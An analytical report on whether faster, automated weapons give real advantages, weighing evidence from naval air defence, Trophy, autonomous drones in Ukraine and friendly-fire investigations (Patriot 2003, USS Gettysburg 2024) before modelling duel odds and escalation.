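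Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called firing such missiles at cheap drones "just a terrible equation for us". The Navy responded by using guns, electronic countermeasures and aircraft against the simpler drones. The USS O'Kane, for example, shot down drones with its five-inch gun while escorting a merchant convoy. These changes saved money, but they also mean that an average over the 15 months combines several different defences.

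The problem grew when Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025. *US Navy Used Munitions at ‘Alarming Rate’ To Intercept Iranian Missiles* reported that Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's acting chief, told senators the Navy was using SM-3 interceptors effectively but "at an alarming rate". Responsible Statecraft estimates that ships fired 130 SM-3s in Israel's defence that month, but notes that a report based on a US official gives 80. Outsiders do not agree on how many were fired or how many hit. Such long-range interceptions also take minutes, so even a perfect record would be little evidence that reacting in under a second is valuable.

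### Guns against rockets and mortars

The US Army took a land-based version of Phalanx to Iraq in 2005 as part of C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar. Radars detect a bomb soon after launch, and a computer fits a curve through its first few positions and extends it to the ground. If the curve ends outside the defended area, the gun need not fire. Otherwise the gun turns and fires shells that self-destruct if they miss, so that fewer fall intact on nearby homes.

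Defenders have more time to respond to a mortar bomb than to a rocket fired at a tank. Suppose the bomb stays in the air for 25 s, the radar needs 5 s to establish its path, and the bomb enters the gun's range 7 s before it lands. An operator then has 13 s to check that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Nobody could calculate the path or aim by hand in that time, so those steps have to be automatic, but the decision to fire does not.

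The radars also sound an alarm, which gives people the few seconds they need to lie flat or reach a shelter. Casualties could therefore fall after a base receives the system even if the gun hits nothing. Many mortar bombs land harmlessly even without any defence. To measure what the gun contributes, an army would have to publish how many bombs were heading for the base, how many the gun destroyed and how many landed inside.

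### Trophy and the last hundred metres

Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Its radars scan in all directions for incoming rockets and missiles. If the computer predicts a hit, a launcher turns towards the threat and fires a tight spray of metal fragments into its path. The system also locates the source of the shot so the crew can fire back.

With active protection, the crew decides only whether to switch the system on, because nobody could approve each interception in time. This makes it the best example of a defence whose value depends on automatic fire.

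The combat evidence is encouraging but comes mostly from interested parties. Israel reported Trophy's first combat interception in March 2011, protecting a Merkava tank near Gaza. Rafael and Israeli officers have since credited it with saving many tanks, especially in the 2014 Gaza war. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many rockets were on course to hit. Also, not every interception saves a tank, because a Merkava's thick armour stops some rockets on its own.

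Attackers have also looked for gaps in these defences. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to drop explosives on Israeli tanks, and in later videos its fighters ran up to tanks and placed charges by hand. These videos are propaganda and often end before the result is clear. Even so, the attacks show why a vehicle's record against rockets fired from the side may not predict how it will do against something slow, close or directly overhead. Faster interception would not help against a charge that a person carries to the tank.

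### Drones that attack without a radio link

Drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous for a different reason, which is that jamming can cut the radio link a pilot normally uses to steer an attack drone. The Polish newspaper article *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* (Rzeczpospolita) explains that in many drones the operator chooses a target and software then takes over the final approach. A drone flying at 25 m/s that loses its link 500 m from a truck has to steer itself for 20 s. A pilot could easily have steered it in that time if the radio had worked.

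Two reports from 2026 describe something more radical, in which the software also chose what to attack.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that *New Scientist* published the first account on 10 June. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy in London. He said that about two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", attacking whatever they recognised as a target.

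OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* reports that Kokhanovskyy was not at the test and that no recording shows the attacks. The drones sent back no video. People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten test drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Finding dead soldiers at the front near Bakhmut does not establish what killed them, and there is no public list of targets that the drones missed or misidentified.

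Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that official policy forbids using AI in the final stage of an attack, which would give the government a reason to stay silent. A drone maker has a commercial reason to describe his technology as deadly. The claim is plausible because the technology exists, but it rests on one man's second-hand account. Later articles can make it look better supported than it is. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* omits that the test took place two years earlier.

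### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the attack, citing a New York Times investigation published on 24 August. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage concluded that people had sent the drone to the station but its software had chosen the exact point to hit.

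The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and carried a small Nvidia computer. It had no antenna for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita points out that this alone would prove little, because the drone could have been following a programmed route. The contents of the computer are stronger evidence. They were unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

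A Russian AI-guided drone was heading for a propane tank at a petrol station when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause was therefore bad flying rather than a misidentified target. A human pilot might have noticed the building, though pilots also crash drones. The choice of target was also alarming, because a propane tank at a petrol station is easy to recognise and likely to have civilians near it.

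Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, considers these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type. According to Rzeczpospolita, she added that this depends on the findings holding up, a condition Tom's Hardware leaves out. Her caution seems right, because all the investigators were Ukrainian and it is easier to tell from the code what the drone could attack than what it was aiming at when it crashed.

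### Jamming or speed

Autonomy protected these drones from jamming, but neither case shows that they benefited from reacting faster. The Ukrainian quadcopters flew for about ten minutes before they began to search, according to the Ukrainian news site Glavcom. The Russian drone headed for a petrol station, a fixed target. In both cases a person with a working radio link would have had time to choose a target.

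Radio silence does, however, give the defender less warning. Many drone detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, warned three days before the strike that the new Molniyas might evade such detectors. Serhii Beskrestnov, the adviser who later told Kyiv residents to stay away from windows, had examined one and written that a drone detector "no longer saves you", in a post quoted in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. If a detector normally gives 30 s of warning and someone first notices a silent drone when it is 5 s away, the defender loses 25 s, even though the drone's processing is no faster.

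To show that speed itself gives an advantage, a test would have to compare the same drones with and without a pilot, in the same place and without jamming. It could measure how often each group hit a target that appeared only briefly. Nobody has published such a comparison from the war. The defenders have begun to adapt. In Zaporizhzhia they have hung about 240 miles of netting and put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software.

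### Why the record does not carry over to people

A ship's missile defence can use a simple rule because few harmless objects fly fast on a path that ends at the ship. War on the Rocks similarly argues that automated air defences complete engagements by themselves only within narrow limits that people have set. A soldier has no signature like a missile's, and may walk down the same street at the same speed as a shopkeeper. If he is wounded or surrenders, he is no longer a lawful target, but he looks much as he did a minute earlier.

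This problem is worse when threats are rare. Suppose software recognises 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If half of the fast objects that approach a warship are missiles, only about one in 100 of the objects it fires at will be harmless. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 fighters, the same software would attack 99 fighters and 99 civilians.

Crewed aircraft and vehicles fall in between. An aircraft can fly fast and straight towards a ship or a battery, as a missile does, but its crew may be friendly. In 2003 Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down both Iraqi missiles and allied aircraft. Software trained to recognise trucks cannot determine from a truck's shape whether it is carrying shells or refugees.

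The consequences of waiting also differ. If Trophy holds fire for half a second, the rocket hits the tank. If a drone circles for another minute before it attacks a parked truck, the truck will often still be there, and a person may have noticed who is inside.

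## Investigations of mistaken engagements

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Both shootdowns began with a system error. In one case the system misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and in the other it reported a missile that did not exist. The crews had little time to notice the errors, and the Army had trained them to trust the system.

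In other accidents, people made the crucial mistake. The captain of a US cruiser decided to fire on two American fighters in 2024, and in the two deadliest cases discussed here, crews misidentified airliners and shot them down. Human control does not prevent every mistake, but it is harder to establish whether people make fewer mistakes than machines, because armed forces publish little about the errors that people catch in time.

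### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its task in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), an independent committee that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had no general air-defence role, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals.

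Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It conceded that the missiles were relatively slow and, unlike Iraq's Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight. But they were fairly demanding targets because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

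The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado, which Patriot classified as an anti-radiation missile. Both airmen died. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time available for the decision at less than ten seconds. The British military's inquiry put it at about a minute. It concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The two figures may be measured from different moments. On either figure, the crew had to weigh the benefit of waiting against the risk that a real missile was about to hit their radar.

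Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to recheck each target before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. With the launchers on standby, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor approached the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

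The standby arrangement nominally put a person in the loop, but the order to get ready had become the order to fire. The officer who gave it either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Patriot allows an interceptor to be aborted in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he did not do so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crew were doing what the Army had trained them to do.

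In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile system. The Defense Science Board devotes one sentence to this attack and does not explain the mistake.

### What went wrong in 2003

The Board cautions that each incident involved a complex chain of failures and that the surviving data were often not enough to establish the exact causes. It is more confident about the general weaknesses that made such accidents likely.

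One shortcoming was in identification friend or foe (IFF), for which the coalition relied on Mode 4, an encrypted military version that performed very poorly. Mode 4 had also done badly in many training exercises, so its failure should not have surprised anyone, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it. With IFF this unreliable, a Patriot crew that received no reply could not tell whether it was facing a missile or a friendly aircraft.

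The Board also found that Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft lacked the communication links and software to share their data and match their tracks, although military planners tended to assume they did this routinely. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. Better links might have prevented the F/A-18's loss, because there would have been good reason to doubt the ballistic missile that Patriot was reporting if no other radar could find it.

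Finally, Patriot was operating largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software. The Board thought this design was necessary for heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days Iraq fired nine missiles at the defended areas, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace.

Hawley traces the mismatch to the system's origins. Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where a mistaken shot was a small risk compared with failing to stop a nuclear missile. Patriot uses the same logic at lower altitudes among friendly and civilian aircraft, where it encounters many more ambiguous objects and a mistake is much harder to excuse.

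The Board recommended giving operators more control, and Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory reached a similar conclusion. They worked separately in the sense that the Board's task force finished in June 2004, before Hawley's team gave its first briefing that October. But both groups drew on the same Army and Air Force inquiries, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had used separate evidence.

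### Crews trained to trust the system

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot and related systems for more than 35 years by 2017. His team studied the accidents at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who wanted to know how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley thinks the causes go back well before the war. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, with little attention to whether people could do those tasks reliably. The Army's operational tests showed that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover the test results, so crews believed that Patriot would not make this mistake.

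Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War made matters worse by convincing the Army that the automatic mode worked. According to Hawley, the Army afterwards shortened training and put less experienced people at the controls. They practised what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and their units tested them on the same drills, so a crew could pass every test without ever having to decide whether the computer was wrong. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

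In experiments on automation bias, volunteers defer to a machine without being told to. The Patriot crews were also trained to defer, and their superiors expected it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the failure was psychological, since even a fully sceptical operator who followed Army procedure might have fired.

Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and regards the accidents as confirmation of that warning. Still, a warning written 11 years in advance is better evidence than an explanation after the fact. The Army's board also harshly criticized the training, concluding that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little preparation.

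The problem continued after the war. Hawley wrote that simulated attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. By then the Army had made wide-ranging software changes, but the crews' training was again inadequate. In 2017 Hawley reported that instructors now taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but that similar mistakes still occurred when a test departed from its script. These tests might be the best available source of error rates because they record mistakes that kill nobody, but Hawley gives no counts.

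### Rare threats among thousands of friendly flights

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, two of which were attacks on allied aircraft. Hawley gives this as a fratricide rate of 18%. The figure is accurate for that war, but 11 engagements are too few to predict the rate in the next one reliably. If they were a random sample, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

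Two losses in 41,000 sorties is also about one in 20,500, or 0.005%. That is an aircrew's average risk per flight of being shot down by a Patriot, whereas the 18% is the proportion of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes. The two rates differ so much because coalition flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

To illustrate the effect of this imbalance, suppose the software wrongly classified 1% of friendly flights as missiles. Patriot's true rate is not public.

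*false alarms = 41,000 × 0.01 = 410*

If the software correctly identified 99% of friendly flights and recognised all nine real missiles, the crews would face 419 alarms, of which about 98% would be false.

| Assumed error rate per friendly flight | False alarms | Real missiles as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | about 4 | 69% |
| 0.005% | about 2 | 81% |

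The last row gives roughly the number of aircraft that Patriot shot down. Its software's error rate may have been higher than 0.005%, because IFF or an operator may have corrected other misclassifications before anyone fired. The F/A-18 also does not quite fit the model, because according to Hawley's later account, its loss began with a false track, not a misclassified aircraft.

Several batteries could also observe the same flight, and each observation was a chance for error. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If each of about 60 units had observed every sortie once, they would have made nearly 2.5 million observations. An error rate of one in a million, which few tests are large enough to detect, would then have produced two or three false alarms.

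A person who reviews the alarms can reduce the number of mistaken attacks, but an operator who rejected 90% of the 410 false alarms would still allow attacks on 41 friendly flights. The operator would also need to recognise the nine real missiles within seconds, after learning from experience that almost every alarm was false.

Reducing the number of friendly aircraft that crews have to assess may therefore help more than modestly improving the software. The Board suggested safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. If crews could safely exclude 90% of friendly flights this way, the 410 false alarms would fall to 41 with no change to the software. However, an enemy who discovered the corridors could try to use them.

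### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, US Navy F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, hours after the carrier's first strikes on the Houthis. The cruiser Gettysburg, which commanded the group's air defence, fired an SM-2 missile at one of them. The jet's two crew members watched the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, and the missile destroyed their aircraft.

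Within about a minute the ship fired at a second F/A-18. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. Air Force Times reports that the ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

In an investigation published in December 2025, the Navy attributed the shots to the captain's decision and called that decision "neither responsible nor prudent", according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The captain and his crew had mistaken the aircraft for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. Such missiles were a real danger that night; the carrier group had shot down two of them and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

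The crew had poor information. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. A new shift had just taken over in the combat information centre without knowing this, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the returning aircraft appeared on their screens as unknown. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble. Observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

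The captain could have known about many of these faults, and investigators concluded that the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the attack. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had taken no part in planning that night's strikes.

The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain firmly enough. It does not mention faulty equipment, so someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that people alone were at fault. But a naval officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said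 that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

More time did not lead to a better decision. Air Force Times reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no cease-fire order for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. That delay is many times longer than the veto window in any of the earlier examples.

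### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Many people took the phrase "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground.

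Later reporting suggests instead that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired three missiles at the American aircraft. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of this account, according to unnamed sources. An Iranian drone had recently killed six US troops at a Kuwaiti port, and one source said the Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the American jets. If this is right, Kuwait is the clearest case here of human error, because one pilot decided to attack three friendly aircraft, with no automatic weapon selecting the targets.

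Janes reports that three Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. The pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit, but CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft makes some kind of raid plausible.

No final investigation report seems to be public as of early October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), which includes reports from September, still cites CENTCOM's 2 March statement for this incident. The account of a lone pilot is therefore provisional and does not establish whether he received a wrong order, had a faulty IFF system or misjudged what he saw.

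### Errors by people, machines and both

The Gettysburg accident resembles one from 3 July 1988. The US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter and approved the shot. The Navy's investigation attributed the misreading partly to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. The Vincennes shot down the airliner only about seven minutes after take-off, but the Patriot crews had far less time.

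The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, an early report on the Gettysburg, called the shootdown especially puzzling because the ship had much better sensors and sensor fusion than the Vincennes. But sensor fusion helps only if the data arrive and the crew know which data to believe. Some of the Gettysburg's equipment meant to prevent a repeat of the 1988 Vincennes shootdown was faulty, and the people relying on it did not know this.

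On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its air defences expected retaliation. Iran's investigators blamed an operator who mistook the airliner for an incoming missile. The unit had moved and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without their permission. Iran was investigating its own forces, and a Canadian team later placed more of the blame on senior officials, who had left the airspace open to civilian flights.

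In June 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 that was towing a practice target during an exercise. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. Both crew members ejected and survived. The system could not distinguish the aircraft from the target it was towing, so the crew's safety depended entirely on when a person let the gun fire.

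In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired during an exercise in South Africa, killing nine soldiers. Nobody seems to have chosen a target. Early press reports named the gun's computer as a possible cause, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot weapon going out of control. The South African military's inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part. If that is correct, the accident shows the danger of the machinery but provides little evidence about software that selects targets.

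| Case | First known error | Decision to fire | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | Captain | 290 |
| A-6, 1996 | Officer gave the order too early | Officer, after which the gun hit the aircraft | 0 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified an aircraft as a missile | Patriot crew accepted the classification | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference created a false missile track | Automatic, once an officer had readied the launchers | 1 |
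| Patriot battery, 2003 | Unexplained | US aircraft's crew, apparently | None reported |
| South African gun, 2007 | Mechanical part broke | Nobody | 9 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Unit failed to realign its radar | Operator | 176 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data link failed | Captain | 0 |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Fighter pilot, reportedly | 0 |

Which error counts as the first depends on how far back an investigator looks. On the Gettysburg, equipment failed before the captain misjudged the aircraft, but people had earlier failed to repair the equipment or warn the new shift. Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado, but people had known about such errors and had not trained the crew to expect them. The South African case is the only one in which a machine seems to have caused the harm without a misjudgement by anyone that day.

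### Does a person at the trigger prevent mistakes?

People decided to fire in the two airliner shootdowns, which account for 466 of the 478 deaths in the table. That number is high mainly because airliners carry many people, and the table lists well-known accidents rather than a random sample, so it is weak evidence about whether people or machines are safer. But the shootdowns do show that having a person make the final decision is not enough to make a weapon safe.

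The weaker claim, that human approval makes mistakes less likely, may well be true, but it depends on whether the person can notice something the machine has missed. Suppose software mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and a supervisor misses one in ten of those errors. Both checks then fail for one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If a broken IFF system misleads both the software and the supervisor, the supervisor might miss nine errors in ten. Both checks would then fail for nine aircraft in 10,000, hardly better than the ten with software alone. These numbers are invented, but the Gettysburg's crew were in a position much like the second case, because their screens marked their own aircraft as unknown.

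Separate information is therefore more useful than another person looking at the same screen. A crew member with a list of aircraft still in the air could have challenged the belief that all of them had landed. On the Vincennes, anyone who checked the altitude readings carefully could have corrected the report that the airliner was descending. Such checks take time, so a longer veto window still helps, even though these captains used theirs poorly.

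Whether a fully automatic Vincennes would have spared the airliner depends on its firing rules. The computer had the correct altitude, so a rule that required a descending target might have prevented the launch, but one that checked only whether the object was approaching at a suitable speed might not have. Removing the Patriot crew would not have saved the F/A-18 over Iraq, because the system was already in automatic mode and its own radar produced the false missile track.

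Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. He would still keep the automatic mode, because a large missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force required specific permission for every Patriot engagement. Patriot did not fire again in that war, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Hawley notes that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came, so it never became clear how much the restriction weakened the defense against them.

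### What investigations cannot measure

An investigation begins because something has gone wrong, so its findings cannot provide an accident rate. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times the same mistake could have happened. The 2003 record is unusually useful because it includes the numbers of engagements and friendly sorties, but comparable figures are not public for most of the other cases.

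Comparisons can mislead even where figures exist. US forces engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles in 15 months around the Red Sea, and the Gettysburg is publicly known to have fired on two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistaken engagement in 200, compared with two in 11 for Patriot in 2003. This difference may come partly from human decisions, but also from better sensors, different threats, fewer friendly aircraft near each engagement and the inclusion of fighter pilots' attacks in the Red Sea figure.

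Errors that people averted are even harder to count. The third F/A-18 that the Gettysburg targeted is on record because the ship had already fired on two others. If the crew had recognised all three in time, the public would probably never have heard of the incident. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly attacked friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but gives no number. The public record usually leaves out the mistakes that supervisors prevent, even if they prevent far more than they allow.

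Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. They may have reasons to blame individuals rather than equipment or senior commanders, or the reverse, and the public often cannot check their findings. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and the Navy removed names, penalties and many conclusions from the published Gettysburg investigation.

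Armed forces could answer some of these questions from records they already keep. The analysts who study the US Navy's engagement data could compare the machine's errors with the crew's corrections if they also counted every alarm on which the crew held fire and identified what caused it. They would need to include quiet days as well as attacks, because a supervisor who catches most errors during a battle may miss one that occurs after months without an alarm.

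## Theory of the advantage and the escalation risk of speed

In theory, a half-second head start can decide a duel between accurate guns at close range, but it hardly matters in a long exchange between people behind walls. The same speed could widen a conflict if automatic weapons fire back more than once for each incoming shot, or if leaders fear losing a war before they can react. How likely either is depends on what the weapons shoot at and what governments believe about each other.

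### A duel with a head start

Suppose two guns, A and B, fire at each other until one scores a decisive hit. A starts firing *t* seconds before B. While firing, A scores decisive hits at an average rate of *a* per second, and B at a rate of *b*. Both rates are constant, so a gun's chance of hitting in the next instant does not depend on how long it has been firing.

The chance that A hits before B starts firing is 1 − exp(−at). If A has not hit by then, both guns are firing, and the chance that A scores the next hit is a/(a + b). Adding the two cases gives:

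*P(A wins) = 1 − exp(−at) + exp(−at) × a/(a + b)*

If guns A and B each average one hit per second and start firing together, each has a 50% chance of hitting first. If A starts half a second earlier, its chance rises to about 70%, because it has a 39% chance of hitting before B fires at all and hits first in half of the remaining cases.

The half-second lead helps this much only because it is a large part of the time a gun needs to hit its target. The table shows A's chance of winning when both guns are equally good.

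| Average time needed for a decisive hit | A leads by 0.5 s | A leads by 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 70% | 98% |
| 2 s | 61% | 89% |
| 10 s | 52% | 63% |
| 60 s | 50% | 52% |

According to the ARI brief, a person needs at least three seconds to understand a situation, so the right-hand column roughly compares an automatic gun with one that waits for approval. The automatic gun wins almost every duel in the top row but gains very little in the bottom row.

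Firing sooner can also reduce a gun's chance of winning. If A gains its half-second by skipping a step that would have doubled its hit rate, it hits once every two seconds while B hits once per second. A then wins 48% of the time, slightly less than if it had completed the step and started level with B.

### What the duel leaves out

The formula ends the duel at the first hit, so it leaves out bullets already in the air. At 600 m a bullet takes about 0.9 s to arrive, and B can keep firing during that time. If each gun fires one decisive shot per second on average, a half-second lead raises A's chance of surviving unhurt from 20% to 34%. Even with that lead, both guns are hit in more than half of duels. The formula's 70% therefore overstates how safe a soldier beside gun A would be.

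Cover can make speed more valuable. If an enemy appears at a window for one second and then moves behind cover where he can't be hit, a gun that fires for the whole second has a 63% chance of hitting him, and one that starts half a second late has a 39% chance.

Decoys reduce the value of speed. Suppose half of the alarms that A responds to come from decoys, and each of these mistakes reveals A's position and gives B the half-second lead. A then wins 70% of the duels that begin with a real alarm and 30% of those that begin with a decoy. This averages to 50%, so A has no advantage even though it is still faster.

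The model also leaves out friendly troops and bystanders. In its terms, a gun that reacts first to an allied patrol wins the duel, as did a Patriot battery that shot down an allied aircraft. Whatever the values of *a*, *b* and *t*, the model can't be used to judge whether an army should have fired.

### Why both sides might automate

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue for a ban on autonomous weapons but accept that speed is a tactical advantage. They note that a weapon that needs no radio link avoids the delay between an operator's command and the machine's response. They object to what happens when both sides pursue this advantage.

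In the top row of the table, A wins 98% of the time if it fires automatically while B waits three seconds for approval. If B automates too, A's chance of winning returns to 50%. Each side therefore does better by automating, whatever the other does, but once both have automated, each has the same chance of winning as when neither had, and there is no longer a pause for human judgement.

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged this pressure in 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except for things that happen faster than humans can react, but might have to reconsider if a rival delegated it. The argument depends on two assumptions, that wars consist largely of fights like those in the top row and that neither side can verify the other's restraint. If most fights are like those in the bottom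 row, a government gives up little by keeping the approval step.

Faster weapons on both sides also shorten the fight without changing the odds. If two evenly matched guns start firing together and both double their hit rate, each still has an even chance of winning, but the average duel lasts half as long. NTI's *Risky Business*, a summary of a seminar by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, makes the same point about whole conflicts, where fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. Horowitz thought automating non-nuclear forces could pose a large risk to stability in a crisis.

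### Two automatic systems reacting to each other

Speed could contribute to escalation in four ways. Two automatic systems may keep reacting to each other. One side may mistake the other's accident for an attack. Leaders may have less time to decide. A government that fears a quick defeat may strike first, or delegate the decision to machines or junior commanders.

According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, Horowitz treats higher speed and reduced human control as separate characteristics of autonomous weapons. The distinction is useful because a slow weapon could start a war by accident if nobody can recall it, and a very fast one may be harmless if it can hit only rockets.

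A flash war would begin with the first of these routes. *Flash Wars*, a commentary from the European think tank ECFR, describes a chain in which one automated system reacts to another, its reaction triggers a third, and so on. A simple calculation shows when such a chain grows.

Suppose a gun on one side of a border fires by mistake and an automatic gun on the other side fires back. Each response is 1.2 times as large as the last and comes half a second later. After ten seconds there have been 20 responses, and the latest is about 38 times the size of the original burst:

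*1.2²⁰ ≈ 38*

If each response is 0.8 times the size of the last, the twentieth is about 1% of the original burst and the exchange has effectively ended. If the first burst is ten rounds, the guns fire about 2,250 rounds in ten seconds in the growing case, but no more than 50 in the shrinking one.

The multiplier is the chance that a shot provokes return fire times the number of shots returned. A gun that responds to 60% of shots with two of its own has a multiplier of 1.2. At 40%, the multiplier is 0.8. A modest change in how often the software fires back can determine whether an exchange grows or dies out.

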